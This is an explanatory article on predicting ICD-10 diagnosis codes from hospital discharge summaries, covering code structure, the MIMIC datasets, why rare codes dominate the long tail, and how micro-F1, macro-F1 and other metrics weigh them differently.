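# Long-tailed ICD-10 code prediction from clinical notes: why rare diagnosis codes make accuracy and fairness hard to assess

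## How hospital notes are turned into ICD-10 codes

Medical coding means translating a patient's hospital record into standard alphanumeric codes for diagnoses and procedures. Much of the world uses diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes. US hospitals use an expanded version of its tenth revision, called ICD-10-CM. The edition that took effect on 1 October 2026 has 74,879 codes, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. A companion set for hospital procedures, ICD-10-PCS, has 79,256 codes, according to ACDIS's *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*.

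Trained people do most of this work, and it is slow. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 30 minutes for one inpatient case. Researchers have been trying to automate the work since at least the 1990s. Their software usually reads the discharge summary, the note a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital, and predicts the codes a human coder would assign. A small number of codes make up much of all coding. Most of the others appear so rarely that researchers have few examples for training or testing the software.

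### The structure of a code

Suppose a patient falls on the stairs at home and breaks the right thigh bone just below the hip. The code for this injury, during the stay in which surgeons repair it, is S72.141A. Its characters run from the general to the particular:

| Characters | What they add |
|---|---|
| S72 | Category: fracture of the femur (thigh bone) |
| S72.14 | Intertrochanteric fracture, a break in the upper part of the bone |
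| S72.141 | Displaced (the pieces have moved apart), right side |
| S72.141A | Active treatment of a closed fracture (no open wound) |

An ICD-10-CM code has three to seven characters. According to *Structure of an ICD-10-CM Code*, a page in the US National Cancer Institute's SEER Training Modules, the first three give the category, the fourth to sixth add details such as cause, body site, severity and side, and the seventh is an extension for injuries, obstetrics and external causes. Hospitals may report only complete codes under the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by CMS and NCHS, the two federal agencies that run the system. S72.141, for example, is invalid without its seventh character. If a code needs a seventh character but has fewer than six before it, the coder fills the gap with an X. Sepsis after an operation is T81.44, which is reported as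 T81.44XA during active treatment.

ICD-10 gives separate codes to diagnoses that differ only slightly. A new hip fracture of one type is coded S72.141A on the right side and S72.142A on the left. If the patient with the right-side fracture is in a rehabilitation unit some weeks later and healing normally, the code is S72.141D. The usual scoring methods require an exact match, so they treat a code for the wrong leg as no better than a code for an unrelated disease such as measles. This level of detail also accounts for much of the system's size. *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2022) puts the older ICD-9 system at more than 14,000 codes and ICD-10 at more than 68,000.

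### One stay, from discharge summary to codes

The patient with the broken hip also has Parkinson's disease and dementia caused by it. The discharge summary mentions a "probable pneumonia" for which the patient received antibiotics. It also lists gallstones that surgeons removed years ago. The laboratory results include a low sodium value that no doctor commented on.

CMS and NCHS call for coders to review the entire record, not just the summary. Coders include a secondary condition only if it led to evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, a longer stay or more nursing, so they leave out old gallstones that led to none of these. They also leave out a low sodium result unless the doctor has indicated that it matters, because they may not infer a diagnosis from an abnormal result alone. If a hospital inpatient has "probable" or "suspected" pneumonia at discharge, coders treat the diagnosis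 as confirmed, but they would not assign a pneumonia code to an outpatient based on the same wording.

The next step is the Alphabetic Index, a long list of clinical terms with the codes they may lead to. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) explains that the index connects the wording of a note to the wording of the classification by covering synonyms and other variants of a term. The right code also depends on context. Motzfeldt and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which occurs 39 times across several chapters of the classification. The index leads to A22.7 under "anthrax" and to T81.44 under "postprocedural". Both codes would be hard to find by working down from the top of the code hierarchy.

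The index alone is seldom enough to determine the code. For the broken hip it gives S72.14-, where the dash means that characters are missing. The coder completes the code using the Tabular List, the full hierarchy of codes with their definitions and notes, by adding characters to show that the fracture is displaced, on the right side and under active treatment. The Tabular List also contains notes on which codes exclude each other and which must appear together.

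The guidelines, now 121 pages long, cover what the other two do not specify, and they set the order of the codes. The principal diagnosis comes first. It is the condition that, after study, proved chiefly responsible for the admission, which here is the fracture. The coder must list Parkinson's disease (category G20) before the dementia it caused (F02.80), because an underlying disease must precede its manifestation. The injury also requires codes from another chapter for the fall and the place where it happened. The final list for this ordinary stay has at least six codes from five chapters.

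### What the codes are used for

The most immediate use of ICD codes is payment. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, describe how US hospitals use the relevant codes from a stay to assign it to one Diagnosis Related Group, a class of cases with a set payment rate. The rate reflects the average resources that patients in the group need, and the principal diagnosis usually has the most influence on which group is chosen. If a coder misses a code that would have moved the stay into a higher-paying group, the hospital receives the rate for a simpler case.

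Health agencies and researchers use the same codes to count disease. Suppose a hospital treats ten patients a year with an uncommon disorder and its coding software misses four of them. Four omissions are hard to notice among the hundreds of thousands of codes that a large hospital assigns in a year, but the statistics for that disorder will be missing 40% of the cases, and a researcher who searches the records for patients to study will find only six. Ji and colleagues add that a diagnosis code often triggers an automated care pathway, and that hospitals rely on codes to check how many patients with a given illness received the right care. A patient without the code is left out of both the pathway and the check.

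### The prediction task

Researchers usually define ICD coding as a set prediction problem, as in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Given a note *d* and a set of possible codes *C*, a program predicts a subset *Ŷ* of *C*, which researchers compare with *Y*, the subset that professional coders recorded for that stay. This is equivalent to answering yes or no for each code in *C*. In the best-known version of the task, set up in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018), *C* has 8,921 codes and an average note has about 16 of them, so the correct answer is "no" for roughly 8,905 codes per note.

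The formal task is narrower than the coder's job. It leaves out the rules on the order of codes, because a set has no order. The program normally receives only the discharge summary, while the coder had the whole record. *C* is also much smaller than the real classification. Motzfeldt and colleagues note that most earlier work covers only the codes that occur in the research data, about a tenth of ICD-10-CM. The task also treats *Y* as correct even if the human coder made a mistake.

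To score a program on a single code, researchers sort the test notes into four groups. Take 1,000 notes and a code that coders recorded on ten of them:

| | Code recorded | Code not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Program predicts the code** | 6 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) |
| **Program does not predict it** | 4 (false negatives) | 988 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of the program's predictions that match a recorded code: 6 of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of recorded codes that the program found: 6 of 10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

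F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN) = 12 / (12 + 2 + 4) = 0.67,

where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients. A program with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18, so it can't make up for missing nearly every case by being careful about the few it reports.

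The F1 formula omits the 988 true negatives because counting them can hide poor performance. The program's accuracy, which includes them, would be 99.4%, but a program that never predicted the code would reach 99.0%, with an F1 of zero. For the whole set of codes, researchers either pool the counts before computing F1 (micro-F1) or compute F1 for each code and average the results (macro-F1), and the two scores can differ greatly.

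### How a classifier scores every code

The standard program is a classifier that gives each code in *C* a score between 0 and 1. Scoring is difficult because a discharge summary has about 1,500 words, of which perhaps five are relevant to any one code, and the relevant words differ from code to code. Mullenbach and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by giving each code its own attention vector, a list of learned numbers that determines which words in the note count for that code. Later classifiers have kept this approach.

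It works in four steps. First, a neural network turns the note into a sequence of vectors h₁, h₂, …, one for each word or word fragment, which represent the word in its context. Second, for a given code with attention vector u, the classifier multiplies u with each word's vector and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

aₙ = exp(u·hₙ) / Σₘ exp(u·hₘ)

If three words produce the values 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the first word dominates. Third, the classifier adds up the word vectors in proportion to these weights, v = Σₙ aₙhₙ, which yields a summary of the note made for this one code. Fourth, it multiplies that summary with another vector w belonging to the code, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

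p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·v + b)))

A raw value of 1.2 becomes a score of 0.77, and a raw value of −1 becomes 0.27. The classifier repeats steps two to four for every code in *C* and predicts each code whose score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would predict the code that scored 0.77 but not the one that scored 0.27.

*PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) combined this scheme with a language model already trained on biomedical text. Such models accept only about 512 word fragments at a time and an average note has about 2,000, so PLM-ICD cuts the note into segments, processes them separately and joins the resulting vectors before the attention step. It is still the trained classifier that researchers usually compare new systems with. Huang and colleagues also tested a language model without per-code attention, which had to use a single summary of the note for all codes. Its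 micro-F1 was 6 points below that of an older network with per-code attention on the 50 most frequent codes, and almost 17 points below on the full set. The two networks also differed in other ways, so attention may not explain the whole gap, but if a single summary is inadequate for thousands of codes, the gap should grow with the number of codes, as it did.

Lowering the threshold captures more of the recorded codes but also produces more false positives, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. Gan and colleagues found that many studies set the threshold to 0.5 without giving a reason. Others tune it on held-out notes. Yock and colleagues run PLM-ICD at 0.45, the value that gave the best micro-F1. A threshold tuned this way applies to every code, common or rare, but the common codes largely determine its value.

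Each code has its own vectors u and w and constant b, which the classifier has to learn from notes labeled with that code. With five such notes there is little to learn from, and with none the classifier will in practice never predict the code.

Other systems use a language model to look codes up. In the system of Motzfeldt and colleagues, the model picks out phrases in the note, searches the Alphabetic Index for them, and checks the candidate codes against the Tabular List and the guidelines. In theory, it can therefore assign any ICD-10-CM code, including those with no training examples. In the system of Yock and colleagues, the model chooses what to search for and in which order, and the software rejects any code that no search has returned.

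### The MIMIC records

Nearly all the public research on this task uses records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Privacy law makes hospital notes hard to share, and the MIMIC databases, which contain this hospital's records with names and other identifying details removed, are far larger than any other public collection. Gan and colleagues mention two others, with 978 and 1,000 admissions.

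*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes intensive care data from 38,597 adult patients between 2001 and 2012. Their median age was 65.8, and 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death in the hospital. The database uses ICD-9 codes. Most studies split its discharge summaries as Mullenbach and colleagues did in 2018, with 47,724 for training, 1,632 for tuning and 3,372 for testing, and no patient in both the training and test sets.

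MIMIC-IV is larger than MIMIC-III, and its patients vary more in how ill they are. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2023) describes adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit from 2008 to 2019, and 2.1% of their hospital admissions ended in death. US hospitals changed from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, so the database contains both. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2024), runs to 2022 and has 546,028 hospitalizations of 223,452 people. The 331,794 discharge summaries are in a separate dataset, *MIMIC-IV-Note*. The data exclude people who only ever came in for planned surgery and recovered on an ordinary ward. They also exclude children, so a code that is routine in a children's hospital may hardly occur.

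The 2023 MIMIC-IV paper explains that professionals assigned the codes for billing after reading the signed notes. Each stay has at most 39 diagnoses, and their order is only approximate, which is one practical reason to score predicted codes as a set and ignore their order. To protect privacy, the dataset's creators also deleted the Social History section from every discharge summary. That section is an obvious place for a doctor to mention homelessness or problems related to living alone, both of which have ICD-10-CM codes. A stay can therefore be labeled with one of these codes even though the sentence that justified it is no longer in the note.

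## What makes a diagnosis code rare

### The size of the tail

MIMIC-IV contains about 122,000 stays that have both a discharge summary and ICD-10 codes. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) counted 26,096 distinct codes in them. Each stay has about 16 codes, which makes nearly two million code assignments, or an average of 75 per code. Half of the codes label at most three summaries, but a small number of very common ones, such as the code for high blood pressure, raise the average. *Probability-Biased Attention over Directed Bipartite Graphs for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 70% of codes occur fewer than ten times. *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) extracted the codes again and found that 18,143 of 26,085, or 69.6%, were that rare.

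These totals include procedure codes as well as diagnosis codes. Nguyen and colleagues linked each summary to the database's diagnosis and procedure tables, and Liu and Nguyen's total is so close to theirs that it must cover both too. Nguyen and colleagues put the combined number of ICD-10-CM and ICD-10-PCS codes at 155,000, so about 17% of all codes occur in the data. Dividing 26,096 by only the roughly 75,000 diagnosis codes would give 35%, about twice the true share.

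Rare codes are numerous but account for few assignments. Liu and Nguyen found that 30,332 of 122,278 notes have at least one code with fewer than ten occurrences, and that these notes have 1.6 such codes on average. That comes to about 49,000 assignments, so a program that ignored all 18,143 of these codes would miss only 2.5% of the total but leave about a quarter of the notes incomplete.

### Four meanings of "rare"

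People who call a code rare may mean any of four things:

- Few of the notes that a classifier learns from have the code.
- Few of the notes that researchers test it on have the code.
- The disease is rare in the population. In US law, for example, a disease is rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country.
- The code never occurs in the training notes.

In coding research, a rare code is usually one with few training examples. The other three conditions often accompany this one, but not always.

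The number of test examples for a code depends partly on how researchers split the notes. Nguyen and colleagues used 90% of their notes for training and about 6% for testing. Only 9,159 of the 26,096 codes occur in their test notes, so almost two thirds have no test case, while just 866 have no training case. Liu and Nguyen used 73% of the notes for training and 16% for testing. A code with 100 training notes would have about 7 test notes under the first split and 22 under the second. Researchers can also deliberately select test notes with rare codes. Yock and colleagues chose 50 of their 150 test notes because those notes contained codes with at most 100 training examples.

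### Rare codes and rare diseases

Rare codes and rare diseases only partly overlap, but authors often move from discussing one to discussing the other. Chen and colleagues write that infrequent codes often correspond to rare diseases or unusual complications, and Liu and Nguyen go from codes with fewer than ten occurrences to "rare and underrepresented diseases" within a few sentences. Some infrequent codes do stand for rare diseases, but others don't stand for a disease at all, such as W59.22, "Struck by a turtle", which Motzfeldt and colleagues give as an example of an extremely rare code. A rare disease may also have no code of its own. The older ICD-9 code 270.6 covers several inherited disorders in which the body cannot remove ammonia properly, so counting the patients with this code doesn't show how many have each disorder.

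A common disease can have a rare code because its patients seldom come to the hospital that supplied the data. Acne is among the most common skin conditions, but its code should be scarce in MIMIC-IV, which has only emergency and intensive care patients from a Boston hospital. Few people go to an emergency department because of acne, and if someone with acne breaks a hip, the coder leaves the acne out because it played no part in the stay. Coders also omit conditions that they should have recorded, which makes those conditions look rarer than they are. Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026), in *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, found that suicide attempts were undercoded in this way in Denmark.

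### One injury, many codes

The classification itself creates many rare codes by dividing common conditions. The hip fracture from the earlier example, S72.14, has two options for displacement, three for the side (right, left or unspecified) and 16 for the seventh character, which gives 2 × 3 × 16 = 96 complete codes.

Suppose a dataset contains 120 stays with this fracture. In 100 of them, the patient has a displaced, closed fracture under active treatment, split evenly between left and right, so two codes have 50 examples each. The other 20 stays involve open wounds, delayed healing and other variants, and are spread across ten other codes with two examples each. Ten of the twelve codes therefore have fewer than ten occurrences, although the injury is not rare in the data.

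The training notes of Nguyen and colleagues contain 25,230 complete codes but only 2,220 different three-character beginnings, which for diagnoses are the categories. The move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 also spread records over more codes. In MIMIC-IV, half of the ICD-9 codes label twelve or fewer summaries each, while half of the ICD-10 codes label three or fewer. This is partly because there are more ICD-9 stays, but also because those stays share fewer than half as many codes.

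Injuries seem to have rare codes more often than other conditions do. Yock and colleagues collected 153 notes with 480 recorded codes for injuries and their external causes. Of these codes, 193 (40%) had at most 100 training examples. The share was 10% in their general sample, even though they had chosen a third of that sample's notes for having rare codes. But 145 of the 480 injury and external-cause codes had more than 1,000 training examples. Some external-cause codes are very common because they are vague. Brown University's *Condition Prevalences*, a table of the most frequent diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, includes W19.XXXA (an unspecified fall) and Y92.9 (an unspecified place).

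### Other hospitals, other years

A code can be common in one hospital and rare in the next. A Brown University table lists 19,540 records of Z37.0, a single live birth, and 9,558 of Z00.6, an examination of a healthy comparison participant in clinical research. (The table seems to include converted ICD-9 codes, so its counts can be higher than those in ICD-10 datasets.) A hospital without a maternity ward would rarely use the first code, and one that runs no clinical studies would rarely use the second. A classifier trained in Boston would have learned both well, but the codes would seldom apply at those hospitals. The opposite problem is more serious, since a code that is routine elsewhere may have only three examples in Boston. How often this happens is unknown. Motzfeldt and colleagues note that no public dataset lets researchers estimate how much differences between clinical settings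 matter.

Codes can also go from absent to common within a few years. Z20.822, the code for contact with or suspected exposure to COVID-19, cannot occur in the data that Nguyen and colleagues used because those data end in 2019. A classifier trained on them could never predict it. In the newer data behind the Brown University table, the code has 33,113 records from 23,629 patients and ranks sixteenth by number of patients.

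Revisions of the classification can also make old examples useless. AAPC's *Deleted ICD-10-CM Codes* lists four codes for vertigo of central origin, one each for the right ear, the left ear, both ears and an unspecified ear. All four ceased to be valid on 30 September 2019, so notes with these codes are no longer examples of any code a coder may assign.

It is harder to establish whether a code is unseen for a general-purpose language model. Its training text may contain no examples from MIMIC-IV but many copies of the code's description from public websites. For every system they test, Yock and colleagues group codes by their frequency in the MIMIC-IV training notes. They acknowledge that the frequencies in a language model's training text may differ, but they did not measure them. Their "rare" codes are therefore rare for PLM-ICD, the classifier they trained on those notes, but not necessarily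 for the language models they compare it with.

### Where researchers draw the line

Studies that define rarity by number of examples use different cutoffs. Liu and Nguyen call a code rare if it occurs fewer than ten times in the whole dataset, including the test notes. Yock and colleagues count only training notes and call a code rare if it has at most 100 examples, uncommon if it has 101 to 1,000, and common if it has more than 1,000. Their rare group includes both codes with no training examples, which PLM-ICD has no chance of predicting, and codes with 100.

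Motzfeldt and colleagues also use a limit of roughly 100, based on a comparison of classifiers in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (Edin, Junge and colleagues, 2023). In that comparison, a code's F1 rose with the logarithm of its training frequency up to about 100 examples and then leveled off. Codes with fewer than 100 training examples also did notably worse in the Danish study by Edin and colleagues, which covered a much broader group of patients. This gives the limit some support, although the Danish analysis used three-character categories instead of complete codes.

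A limit based on rank can place even common diagnoses in the tail. In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) present a classifier designed to explain its predictions through medical concepts. They test it on 50 of the most common diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, divided by frequency into a "head" of 16 codes, a middle group of 16 and a "tail" of 18. The least frequent of the 50, D72.829 (elevated white blood cell count), has 9,435 admissions. By their counts, the tail also includes constipation, insomnia and gout, each with more than 11,000 admissions.

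Some of those admissions may lack a usable discharge summary, and only 70% of the notes were used for training. But even if half of the 9,435 admissions were excluded, about 3,300 training notes would remain for D72.829, or 33 times the limit that Yock and colleagues use. The table applies the three limits to this code and to three invented codes, assuming that 73% of the notes for the invented codes are used for training.

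| Code | Fewer than 10 notes in the dataset | At most 100 training notes | Last 18 of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code with 6 notes | Rare | Rare | Not in the test |
| Invented code with 40 notes | Not rare | Rare | Not in the test |
| Invented code with 2,000 notes | Not rare | Not rare | Not in the test |
| D72.829 | Not rare | Not rare | "Tail" |

Sved and Lu report that their classifier remains competitive on the tail, but their tail consists of some of the best-documented codes in the database, so the result is not evidence about codes with few examples. They also argue for macro-F1, which gives every code equal weight, so that rare but clinically important diagnoses are not ignored. Their test contains no such diagnoses under either of the other two limits. They do mention that coding with the full set of codes would bring further long-tail problems.

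Sved and Lu's original top 50 did not include D72.829. They added it as one of three replacements after removing Z20.822 and two codes for the place where an injury happened. The three removed codes had scored close to zero in early experiments, and Sved and Lu considered the evidence for them in discharge notes unreliable. So a code can have thousands of examples and still be very hard to predict.

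The invented code with 40 notes is a less extreme case, but probably a more common source of confusion. Liu and Nguyen would put it in their frequent set, while Yock and colleagues would call it rare. Two studies that report results for "rare codes" may have none of those codes in common.

### Two benchmarks from the same stays

The limit of ten occurrences also separates the two main ICD-10 benchmarks that researchers have built from MIMIC-IV. Nguyen and colleagues kept every code. The benchmark from *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* leaves out codes with fewer than ten occurrences, which removes about 70% of them. Liu and Nguyen give figures for both versions, using the same notes:

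| | All codes | Codes with ten or more occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 122,278 | 122,278 |
| Distinct codes | 26,085 | 7,942 |
| Average codes per note | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The smaller benchmark has the same notes but leaves rare codes out of the correct answers. Suppose coders recorded 16 codes for a stay, one of which occurs in only six stays. In the larger benchmark, a program has to find all 16. In the smaller one, it gets a perfect score for the note if it finds the other 15 and adds nothing else, even though the note still contains the text that led the coder to the sixteenth. This affects the 30,332 notes that have at least one of the excluded codes.

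The smaller benchmark still has a long tail. A code that occurs exactly ten times is included, and under the split Liu and Nguyen describe, it has about seven notes for training, one for tuning and two for testing.

Both benchmarks cover "MIMIC-IV ICD-10", so the number of codes is the easiest way to tell which one a study used. It also helps make sense of figures that seem to conflict. Motzfeldt and colleagues put MIMIC's share of ICD-10-CM at a tenth, or about 7,000 codes, which is close to the size of the smaller benchmark and far below the 26,096 codes that occur in the records.

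## How averaging over codes changes the measured accuracy

A test of a coding program yields an F1 score for every code, often thousands of them, and researchers have to condense these into a few numbers. The method they choose can change the result by a factor of ten. Suppose a test covers 13,000 notes and ten codes. Human coders assigned one common code to 1,000 of the notes. The program finds 800 of these and wrongly predicts the code for 200 other notes, so its F1 for the code is 0.8. The other nine codes are rare, and coders assigned each to only two notes. The program never predicts them, so its F1 for each is zero. The program's overall F1 is either 0.79 or 0.08, depending on the averaging method.

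Real results vary just as widely. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* reports these scores for one classifier, PLM-ICD, on one set of test notes. They cover the 7,942 ICD-10 codes that occur at least ten times in MIMIC-IV.

| Measure | Score (%) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | 58.5 | How well do the predictions match the record when all codes are in one pool? |
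| Macro-F1 | 21.1 | How well does the classifier do on the average code? |
| Exact match | 0.4 | For what share of notes is the whole set of codes right? |
| Precision at 8 | 69.9 | What share of the eight top-scored codes for a note did coders record? |
| Mean average precision | 61.9 | How close to the top of the ranking are the right answers? |
| Macro AUC-ROC | 96.6 | For the average code, how often does a note with the code outscore a note without it? |

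### Pooling the codes or averaging them

Micro-F1 applies the F1 formula to the pooled counts. If TPⱼ, FPⱼ and FNⱼ are the counts for code j, then

Micro-F1 = 2 × Σⱼ TPⱼ / (2 × Σⱼ TPⱼ + Σⱼ FPⱼ + Σⱼ FNⱼ) = 1,600 / (1,600 + 200 + 218) = 0.79.

The nine rare codes add only 18 false negatives to the 200 from the common code. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores of all |C| codes:

Macro-F1 = (1 / |C|) × Σⱼ F1ⱼ = (0.8 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.08.

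Micro-F1 barely reflects performance on rare codes. If the program found all 18 rare positives with no false alarms, micro-F1 would rise only from 0.79 to 0.80, while macro-F1 would rise from 0.08 to 0.98.

Macro-F1 doesn't reflect how often each code is used, and it can depend on very few notes. If the program found one of the two positives for one rare code among 13,000 notes, its F1 for that code would be 0.67 and macro-F1 would nearly double, from 0.08 to 0.15. In the version of MIMIC-IV that keeps every code, Nguyen and colleagues count 18,483 codes with ten or fewer notes and 626 with more than 500. The rare codes carry 71% of the weight in macro-F1 and the common ones 2.4%, although coders use the common ones most.

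The two averages can therefore rank programs differently. Liu and Nguyen trained a classifier on ICD-9 and ICD-10 notes together and compared it with PLM-ICD on the 7,942 codes. Their classifier has a macro-F1 of 29.9, almost nine points above PLM-ICD, but its micro-F1 is half a point lower. Based on these figures, a hospital that wants fewer corrections across its whole workload has no reason to switch from PLM-ICD, though a registry that collects cases of many uncommon conditions probably does.

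### Two formulas called macro-F1

A second formula for macro-F1 averages precision and recall separately over all codes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both formulas in the literature and proved that their results can differ by as much as 0.5.

If a program assigns one code too rarely (precision 1.0, recall 0.1) and another too often (precision 0.1, recall 1.0), its F1 is 0.18 on each code, so the average of the F1 scores is also 0.18. The alternative formula averages precision and recall over the two codes first. Both averages are 0.55, so the alternative macro-F1 is 0.55 as well. The program handles both codes badly, but the alternative score is higher because high precision on one code offsets low precision on the other, and the same happens with recall.

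The F1 score calculated from average precision and average recall is never lower than the average of the per-class F1 scores, and the two measures can rank classifiers differently. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a change that favors one class raises the first measure from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the average F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the average F1, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the other measure is harder to interpret because it mixes the precision of each class with the recall of all the others. The difference is likely to matter in coding, where a classifier may assign rare codes very cautiously and common ones much more freely.

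### Codes that never occur in the test notes

Suppose we add ten codes to the example that have no positives among the 13,000 notes. If the program correctly never predicts them, every count used to calculate their F1 is zero, so each F1 is 0 / 0, which is undefined. Researchers can either enter a zero for each of these codes, which lowers macro-F1 from 0.08 to 0.8 / 20 = 0.04 even though the program has made no new mistake, or leave the codes out, which keeps it at 0.08.

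Nguyen and colleagues found that only 4,085 of the 8,922 codes in MIMIC-III occur in the test notes under the usual split. *Medical code prediction with multi-view convolution and description-regularized label-dependent attention* (2018) puts the share of absent codes at 54% and therefore does not report macro-F1 for the full set of codes. *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (2022) instead averages only over the codes that appear in the test set.

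*Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* reported in 2023 that earlier work had calculated macro-F1 in a "sub-optimal" way and that correcting this doubled the score. The likely explanation is how earlier work treated codes absent from the test set. Only 4,085 of the 8,922 codes appear there, so if each absent code counts as zero, even a perfect classifier can score only 46%. Leaving the absent codes out multiplies every macro-F1 by 2.2. Switching from the alternative formula to the average of the F1 scores could not have doubled the score, because that switch can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The doubling therefore does not mean that classifiers had become better at rare codes, and macro-F1 scores from before and after the correction are not comparable.

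If macro-F1 leaves out absent codes, it does not count wrong predictions of them. Suppose the program wrongly predicts each of the ten absent codes for 20 notes. These 200 errors would give a coder extra work and lower micro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.72, but macro-F1 would not change. One compromise is to leave out an absent code only if the program never predicts it, and to count its F1 as zero otherwise.

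### The same classifier on different sets of codes

Macro-F1 also depends heavily on which codes researchers include in the first place. PLM-ICD has these scores on three sets of ICD-10 codes from MIMIC-IV:

| Codes included | Number of codes | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 most frequent | 50 | 73.3 | 69.0 |
| Ten or more occurrences | 7,942 | 58.5 | 21.1 |
| All | 26,096 | 57.0 | 4.9 |

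The second row is from *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*. The first and third are from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained the classifier separately and split the notes differently. From the second row to the third, micro-F1 barely changes but macro-F1 falls by three quarters.

Some of that fall may come from codes that are absent from the test set. Nguyen and colleagues do not say how they scored these codes, which make up almost two thirds of the total. If they scored them as zero, a perfect program would have a macro-F1 of 35, and PLM-ICD's 4.9 would correspond to about 14 on the codes that do occur. That would still be well below 21.1, as one would expect when so many of the extra codes have only a few training examples.

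*Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a fourth set of codes, with all 16,155 diagnosis codes and no procedure codes, but kept the division of notes from the 2023 comparison. Its best system, a language model trained to write codes in a new notation that groups them by meaning, reached a micro-F1 of 59.5 and a macro-F1 of 12.2. That macro-F1 can't be used to judge whether the system is better or worse than PLM-ICD, which scored 21.1 and 4.9, because the averages cover different codes.

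Motzfeldt and colleagues isolated a smaller effect, that of the candidate list's length, by running PLM-ICD on the same notes with two lists of codes. With about 6,000 candidates, it had a micro-F1 of 0.46 and a macro-F1 of 0.21. When they restricted it to the roughly 1,000 codes that occur in their evaluation data, the scores rose to 0.48 and 0.25. The shorter list removes codes that the model could wrongly predict, but a hospital can't know in advance which codes will occur.

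### Scores for whole notes

A coder works through one stay at a time, so some measures start from the note. Let Yᵢ be the set of recorded codes for note i and Ŷᵢ the set of predicted codes. Sample-averaged F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all N notes:

Sample-averaged F1 = (1 / N) × Σᵢ 2|Yᵢ ∩ Ŷᵢ| / (|Yᵢ| + |Ŷᵢ|),

where |Yᵢ ∩ Ŷᵢ| is the number of codes in both sets. Every note counts equally, however many codes it has. Take a simple stay with two recorded codes, both of which the program finds, and a complicated one with 30, for which it predicts 30 codes and gets 12 right. The F1 scores of the notes are 1.0 and 0.4, so the sample average is 0.70. Micro-F1 pools the 32 codes and comes to only 0.44. A good sample average can therefore hide poor work on the most complicated patients.

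The Jaccard score divides the number of codes in both sets by the number in either:

Jaccard = |Yᵢ ∩ Ŷᵢ| / |Yᵢ ∪ Ŷᵢ|.

For the complicated stay, the Jaccard score is 12 / 48, or 0.25. For a single note, the score equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it adds no new information, but it is lower than F1 unless F1 is 0 or 1. Researchers usually average it over notes.

Exact match is the share of notes for which the two sets are identical:

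Exact match = (number of notes with Ŷᵢ = Yᵢ) / N.

The exact match ratio matters for full automation because it estimates the share of stays a hospital could process without a human correcting anything. PLM-ICD scored 0.4%, or roughly 80 of nearly 20,000 test notes. Gan and colleagues cite a British study of 50 hospital episodes in which human coders reached 54%, though the test conditions differ too much for a direct comparison.

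Exact match gives no credit for a partly correct set of codes. If each note had 16 codes and a program found each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others and with no false alarms, it would get the whole set right in only 44% of notes, since 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44. A program that missed one code in every note would score zero, the same as one that got every code wrong.

These averages over notes are not much better than micro-F1 at showing errors on rare codes. Suppose every note has 15 common codes and one rare code, and the program always finds the 15 and misses the rare one. Sample-averaged F1 is 0.97 and the average Jaccard score is 0.94. Exact match is zero, which shows that the predictions for every note contain an error, but not that the error is always on the rare code.

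### Measures that use the ranking

F1 is calculated after a threshold has turned a classifier's scores into yes or no. Suppose a classifier gives the only two notes with a rare code scores of 0.30 and 0.25 for that code, and every other note a score below 0.10. These scores separate the notes perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.45, the value Yock and colleagues use for PLM-ICD, the classifier predicts the code for none of the notes and its F1 for that code is zero. Ranking measures can show that the classifier has learned something about the code and that the threshold caused the zero.

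Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scored codes for a note that coders recorded:

Precision at k = (recorded codes among the top k) / k,

which researchers average over notes. Mullenbach and colleagues chose this measure with a particular use in mind, a tool that shows a coder a fixed number of suggestions. If six of eight suggestions are right, precision at 8 is 0.75. Recall at k divides the same six by the number of recorded codes, which gives 0.375 for a note with 16.

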